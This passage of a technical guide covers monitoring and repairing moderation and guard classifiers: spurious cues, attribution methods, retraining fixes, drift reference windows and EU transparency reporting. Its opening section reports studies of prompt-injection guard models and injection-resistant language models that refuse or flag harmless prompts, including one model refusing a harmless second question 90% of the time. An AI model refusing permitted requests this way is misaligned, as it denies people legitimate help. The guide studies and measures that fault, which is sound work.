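| ProtectAIv2 | 14% | 54% | 24% |
| LakeraGuard | 9% | 59% | 48% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7% | 12% | 2% |
| FMOPS | 65% | 87% | 79% |
| Deepset | 66% | 88% | 87% |

Li and colleagues state that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure comes from comparing different prompts. Removing the trigger words from 113 prompts isolates their effect better. This lowered ProtectAIv2's rejection rate by 30 percentage points but LakeraGuard's by only 11, so LakeraGuard must have reacted mostly to something else in the prompts, which a word list alone wouldn't reveal.

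One such cue is position in the prompt. Li and colleagues also tested language models that developers had fine-tuned to resist injected instructions. When given two harmless exam questions in one prompt, one of these models refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. A team can test for this by swapping the order of the questions.

Lek and colleagues tested guard models for overreactions by revealing prompts from left to right in steps of 10%. Many guards' scores jumped from near 0 to near 1 when an alarming fragment appeared. A jump isn't necessarily a mistake, because some words justify a high score. More importantly, the score should fall again when later words make the harmless meaning clear. Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each help it predict masked words in the text. Its scores changed more gradually, and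 it wrongly flagged 12% of the PHTest prompts.

These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, because every test prompt contains a word that could trigger the guard. If 1% of a site's harmless posts contain such words and the guard flags 20% of those, the false alarm rate rises by at most 0.2 percentage points. But all of that increase falls on people who discuss subjects such as pest control, programming or crime fiction.

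A team can monitor whether a guard model flags harmless text because of its wording by testing it on a few hundred pairs of harmless texts, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I stop a Python process?". For each new model and policy, the team can track the share of pairs in which the guard flags only the first text.

### Attribution to internal features

Highlighted words can't show a cue such as dialect or a general topic very clearly. Sparse autoencoders, which Dai and colleagues used to sort Reddit posts by concept, may help. Applied to a language model's internal vectors, a sparse autoencoder approximates each vector h as a weighted sum of a few directions:

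h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_m d_m

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and its activation aᵢ is zero for most texts. The vector b is the same for every text. A researcher might find that one feature is active mainly in insults, however they are spelled. Attribution methods can then divide a score among features instead of words.

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, using 32,768 features from one layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained two simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and explained the classifiers with SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input. They then changed 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how each change affected its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

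For the nonlinear classifier, the three methods' feature rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none was statistically significant. Agreement between methods was therefore weak evidence that they had found the features that mattered to GPT-2.

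A monitor depends on averaging, which gave mixed results. For features active in a given sentence, averaged SHAP values predicted the size of an effect about as well as or better than the sentence's own values. But the averages were misleading about the effect's direction, with correlations of −0.31 and −0.44 for the two classifiers, compared with 0.14 and 0.09 for the sentence's own values.

The researchers also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP separated changed features from others with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.52, barely above chance. A monitor with this weakness might detect a new cue but miss when an old one disappears, which can be the first sign that a classifier is about to fail.

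The low correlations are weaker evidence against SHAP than they appear, because SHAP explained the small sentiment classifiers, while the effects were measured on GPT-2's choice of next word. A correct explanation of a classifier could still correlate weakly with GPT-2's behaviour. A team monitoring a guard could avoid this mismatch by attributing the difference between the verdict logits directly to the features. The study also covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

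Attribution to internal features isn't ready to trigger alarms. It requires the guard model's weights and an autoencoder trained for that model, and the same feature number may mean something different after retraining. For now, a team could use it to look for possible spurious cues in a frozen guard model, then turn off each suspect feature and check whether the verdict changes.

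## Correcting the classifier and restarting the monitor

Once a team has used edit tests and labelled posts to confirm a fault, it has to choose a correction that fits the cause. Every correction can create new errors.

| Confirmed fault | Response | What the response can break |
|---|---|---|
| Users are being harmed now, and a repair will take weeks | Send affected posts to moderators | The review queue grows and posts wait longer |
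| Scores rank posts well, but too many or too few pass the threshold | Move the threshold | Fewer false alarms mean more missed abuse, or the reverse |
| The classifier relies on a spurious cue | Add counterexamples, penalise the cue or retrain the last layer | The classifier may miss attacks that contain the cue |
| A word or rule has changed its meaning | Relabel old posts and retrain with recent ones | The classifier may forget older kinds of abuse |
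| The fault arrived with a new version | Return to the earlier version | Other repairs in the new version are lost |

Sending posts to moderators works only if the team selects a small share of them. On the forum in the earlier sample record, "gammon" appears in 3% of 840,000 weekly posts. Reading all 25,200 would take 210 hours a week at 30 seconds each. If the problem is false alarms, the team can send moderators only the flagged posts whose scores would fall below the threshold without the word, which takes one extra classifier call per flagged post.

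Moving the threshold is a poor remedy for a spurious cue. In the earlier edit test, harmless posts containing "gay" had logits of up to 2.0, while the forum's threshold was 1.39. A threshold just above 2.0 would clear those posts but also let through abusive posts on any subject that score between the two values. Raising it only for posts that contain "gay" would make attacks on gay people harder to catch than other attacks.

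Counterexamples are correctly labelled texts in which the cue appears without the label it usually predicts. In the Wikipedia comments used to train Jigsaw's early classifier, about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic. A sample of 100,000 comments would include about 500 with the word, 288 of them toxic. Adding 2,500 harmless comments containing the word would reduce the toxic share of comments with the word to 288 in 3,000, or 9.6%, the same as in the whole dataset. The new comments should resemble ordinary posts in length and style, or the classifier may learn to recognise their source instead.

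When a word's meaning has changed, adding new labels to old ones may not be enough. In the earlier "snowflake" example, moderators would once have removed 10 of 200 posts and would now remove 120 of the same 200. If the team combines both sets of labels, only 33% of the examples are labeled abusive, so the classifier will probably keep letting these posts through. The team should relabel the old posts under today's rules. It should keep the rest of the old data because older kinds of abuse can return.

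Before returning to an earlier version, the team should run it on the current week's posts, since it may not recognise newer slang. Users of a hosted service can do this only if the provider keeps old versions available.

### Penalising the attribution of identity words

A team can also use attributions during training. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

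L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the usual classification loss, φ(w) is the attribution of a listed identity word w, and the sum covers every such word in the text. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. If "gay" has an attribution of 1.2 and α is 1, the word adds 1.44 to the loss. Halving the attribution reduces this to 0.36.

The attribution method, sampling and occlusion, uses a language model to generate different words around the identity word. In each version of the text, it replaces the identity word with padding and measures the change in score, then averages the changes. The penalty therefore acts on the word's average effect across contexts, so the classifier can still treat "women" differently after "I hate" than after "I met".

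Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. Annotators had labelled 2,027 of the posts as hateful. The researchers chose 25 identity words from the strongest features of a simpler classifier. To measure false alarms, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing these words and assumed that none was hate speech. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

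| Version of BERT | F1 on Gab | Hateful Gab posts caught | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.68 | 67% | 22% |
| Identity words deleted from all texts | 0.63 | 60% | 10% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 0.70 | 69% | 17% |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 0.67 | 69% | 10% |

The stronger penalty more than halved the false alarms on news articles. Deleting the words also more than halved them, but that classifier caught fewer hateful posts. However, a repair that works on news articles may not work on a forum. On Gab itself, precision fell from 70% to 64% with the stronger penalty, so a larger share of the flagged posts were false alarms.

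The researchers also trained classifiers on 7,896 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. For these classifiers, the stronger penalty reduced false alarms on news from 7.7% to 4.6%.

A later reproduction was only partly successful. In *Reproducibility Report*, Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) reran much of the original code. For Gab with the weaker penalty, false alarms on news fell from 30% to 25%, but results varied by about 5 points between runs, so the improvement could be chance. For Stormfront with the stronger penalty, false alarms rose from 8.1% to 9.1%, yet Purohit and colleagues conclude that they reproduced the Stormfront improvement. They report no result for the stronger penalty on Gab, which had produced the largest benefit in the original study.

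### When reliance moves to another word

A lower attribution for a penalised word doesn't prove that the repair worked, because training forced that number down. The classifier may have started to rely on a related word instead. Suppose a forum's classifier scores the harmless post "The gay pride march starts at noon" before and after such a repair:

| Version | "gay" | "pride" | Other words | Score |
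|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.8 |
| After | 0 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 1.8 |

The attribution of "gay" has dropped to zero, but the post still scores above the threshold of 1.39. The corrected classifier would even pass the original edit test, since deleting "gay" no longer changes the score.

Kennedy and colleagues compared the average attributions of words before and after the penalty. Listed words such as "muslim" fell far down the ranking. So did "mosques" and "muhammad", which weren't on the list, so the classifier didn't shift its reliance to these related words. Words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" rose, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the classifier had learned more from context. But "alive" and "stayed" also entered the top 20, and neither is a good reason to call a post hateful. The researchers didn't test whether these words caused new errors.

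A team should therefore require four checks before it accepts a repair:

1. Delete the cue from harmless posts and confirm that the score barely changes.
2. Replace the whole subject, for example by changing "gay pride march" to "spring flower show", and check the score again.
3. Measure the false-alarm rate on harmless posts about the group and the share of attacks on the group that the classifier misses.
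4. Calculate attributions with a method that the training didn't penalise, and look for words that have gained influence.

The third check is the most important because it doesn't require guessing which cues the classifier now relies on. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false alarm rate from 20% to 10%, a team needs about 200 harmless posts for each version, or fewer if both versions score the same posts.

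### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier may have learned the right evidence but give it too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a model that identified birds partly by the background. Its accuracy was 74% on the group of images where it did worst, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The model had learned to recognise the birds, but the original backgrounds were overriding that evidence.

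Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps most of the network and replaces only its last layer. For a text classifier, this layer computes the score from the text's internal vector h:

f(x) = w · h(x) + b

The team collects labelled texts that it didn't use in training and groups them by label and cue, such as toxic comments that mention Muslims and harmless comments that mention Muslims. It draws the same number of texts from each group so that the cue no longer predicts the label, then fits new weights w and a new constant b to this sample. The fitting takes minutes on one graphics processor.

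The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels, toxic and harmless. Kirichenko and colleagues used human annotations of the identities. Ravuru and Srivastava instead formed groups automatically with the rules that UNMASK discovered and verified.

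| BERT repair | Source of groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Human annotations | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | UNMASK's rules | 58.97% → 71.84% | 92.59% → 90.99% |

Using UNMASK's groups raised RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy from 55.66% to 72.12%. Automatic rules can therefore replace identity annotations in this dataset, though the team still needs toxicity labels. The repair also lowered BERT's average accuracy by 1.6 points, which means 16 more errors per 1,000 comments.

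BERT's worst group before the repair was toxic comments that mention Christians, so the low figure came from missed abuse, and these gains don't show that the repair reduced false alarms. Balancing the groups also makes half the training texts toxic. If 10% were toxic before, this alone would raise the logits by about ln(9), or 2.2, and the classifier would flag more comments of every kind. Part of the improvement could therefore come from effectively lowering the threshold. A team can check by comparing the old and repaired classifiers with thresholds set so that both flag the same share of posts.

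The team should also remove legitimate reasons for a toxic label, such as the insults on UNMASK's list, from the cues before it forms the groups. Balancing toxic and harmless comments that contain insults would reduce the last layer's weight on those words.

When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated their edit tests on BERT after the repair, the average effect of removing a cue had fallen by 62%. With a reduction of that size, removing a cue that used to lower the toxicity probability by 50 percentage points would still lower it by 19.

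They also tested a repair called product of experts. A small model learns to predict the label from the cues alone, and its output is combined with the main classifier's during training. Training then puts less pressure on the main classifier to learn what the cues already explain. With UNMASK's cues, the repaired classifier raised fewer false alarms but missed more toxic comments for all eight identities, compared with the average of three versions that used simpler methods to find cues. The differences were as large as 6 points in each direction, while average accuracy across the 16 groups hardly differed. A team that measured only false alarms would have chosen UNMASK's version without noticing that it protected these groups less well from abuse.

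Retraining the last layer fails if the useful information isn't available there. On language inference, it reduced BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62% to 38%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the cues in this task were spread across three labels in a way that one new layer couldn't correct. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They select features from all layers instead and report higher worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

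### Asking people to correct explanations

Spurious cues can also hide drift from a monitor. If a model relies mainly on a cue that still predicts the label, its error rate and explanations may stay stable while other relationships in the data change. Lalletti and Teso (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift*, therefore propose correcting the model during monitoring. Their system has five steps:

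1. Calculate SHAP values for incoming examples at regular intervals.
2. Compare them with earlier values and pass the difference to a drift detector, such as Page–Hinkley.
3. Check whether a few features account for most of the latest explanation.
4. If so, ask a person which of those features are spurious.
5. Add training examples in which the spurious features have random values, and update the model.

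The third step uses entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is a feature's share of the total attribution. H is 3.3 when ten words have equal shares, and 0.7 when one word has 91% and the other nine have 1% each. A low value triggers a request for help.

Lalletti and Teso tested the system on two non-text data streams. One had 40,000 simple images described by shape, colour and size, with three changes in the rule that determined the label. The other had 45,312 records of Australian electricity prices, with three likely changes that a separate detector had identified. They planted a spurious cue in each stream and used three simple models, including logistic regression. Without corrections, the detector missed most changes or raised many false alarms. With corrections, it found several more changes in time but still made mistakes. The number of feedback requests ranged from 13 to 106 on the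 images and was at most five on the electricity data.

The results are preliminary, and the system would need changes for moderation. Its models kept learning from labels that arrived with the data, but deployed text classifiers are usually frozen and labels are scarce. Entropy is also a doubtful way to choose posts for review. Low entropy can be legitimate, as in a post with one obvious insult, and a dialect cue spread over 20 words would have high entropy and might never reach a reviewer. A moderation team could instead ask reviewers about words that triggered an alarm, then use confirmed mistakes as counterexamples. The team should date these judgements and recheck them, because a harmless word may later become an insult.

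### Making a new reference window

After an update, the team needs a new reference window. If only the classifier changed, the team can keep the old texts and recalculate their attributions with the new version. If the texts have changed permanently, for example because "gammon" is now mainly an insult, the team should use recent posts, or the same alarm will keep returning.

If a recent window becomes the new reference, any remaining fault becomes part of the standard. The team should adopt the window only after the repair has passed the edit tests and the subgroup checks. It should also keep its first reference texts as a fixed comparison, to catch small changes that add up across resets. For example, if the alarm triggers only for changes of at least 0.1 and a word's average attribution rises by 0.08 before each of five resets, the total rise is 0.4, but no comparison with the latest reference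 triggers the alarm.

The team also needs to recalculate the alarm limits. If it has kept the random samples from its 19 stable weeks, it can score them with the new version rather than wait another 19 weeks. With 10,000 posts per week, word deletion would take about 46 hours at the speed estimated earlier. The team must redraw samples of flagged or near-threshold posts, because the new version flags different posts. Any running totals used to detect slow changes should restart at zero.

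For the first few weeks after the update, the team can keep running the old classifier on a small random sample to separate changes in the texts from changes in the classifier. Users may also respond to the update, such as by trying new spellings once the old ones stop working.

### What to log

The record of a correction should let someone who wasn't involved see why the team made it and whether it worked. This invented entry continues the forum example:

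| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | "gay" raises the scores of harmless posts |
| Evidence | Removing the word lowers the logit by 2.3 on average; control edits change it by 0.02 |
| Policy ruling | The word alone is never a reason to remove a post; example pairs attached |
| Correction | Version 8 replaces version 7; 2,500 counterexamples added, full retraining |
| Edit test after repair | Removing the word lowers the logit by 0.2; replacing the whole subject lowers it by 0.3 |
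| Harmless posts about gay people flagged | 18% → 6%, from 200 posts |
| Attacks on gay people missed | 12% → 14%, from 200 posts |
| Threshold | Logit 1.39 → 1.55, to flag the same share of all posts |
| Reference window | Same four weeks of posts, rescored with version 8 |
| Approval | Names of the policy lead and engineer, with date |
| Condition for reversal | Return to version 7 if a monthly audit finds that more than 20% of attacks are missed |

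The team should store the texts, labels and attribution settings behind these figures, as far as its privacy rules allow, and keep version 7 in working order. With 200 posts, the rise in missed attacks from 12% to 14% could be due to chance, so the monthly audit should keep measuring the rate of missed attacks.

### What EU law requires platforms to report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish information about their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Micro and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform, defined as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Very large platforms must also break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

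*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (European Commission, 2024) requires companies to report accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, with separate rows for each moderation system, such as each classifier. They must describe how they calculated the figures and, where possible, should explain how accuracy varies between groups such as demographic categories. They must also explain any substantive change in how they calculate or define the figures. Very large platforms report every six months and other services every year, within two months of the end of the period. The reports must stay public for at least five years.

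These accuracy requirements don't include attributions, drift measurements or edit tests, and they leave companies considerable freedom to choose the texts and labels on which they measure accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) had warned that the share of correct decisions is a poor measure when harmful posts are rare, and that the law didn't specify what data to measure it on. The template addresses the first problem by requiring precision and recall.

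*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight large platforms' first reports in the common format, which cover July to December 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 but a recall of 0.52. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 for user content but a recall of 0.0015, so its automated system caught about 15 of every 10,000 harmful items. If YouTube calculated both figures on the same data, about 1.1% of the items were harmful, and a system that flagged nothing would have had almost the same accuracy.

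Many of the language figures were missing. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead of language, Pinterest reported neither, and X covered only seven of the 24 official languages. Platforms also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, and its totals often differed from those in the platforms' reports. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the database contained 0.15 million. A company can reduce such discrepancies by producing its report and its database records from the same log.

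A team can't tell from the number of automated removals how many were mistakes. The DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that evaluating an automated system requires human judgement. The labelled audits a team needs for monitoring can supply that judgement if they include randomly chosen posts that the classifier didn't flag. Those posts are needed to estimate recall, which depends on how much abuse the classifier missed.

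A team should calculate these figures for each classifier version and language as well as for the whole reporting period. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of harmful posts for three months and 65% for the next three. If both periods have the same number of harmful posts, recall for the six months is 75%, and readers can't tell from that figure alone that the classifier got worse.
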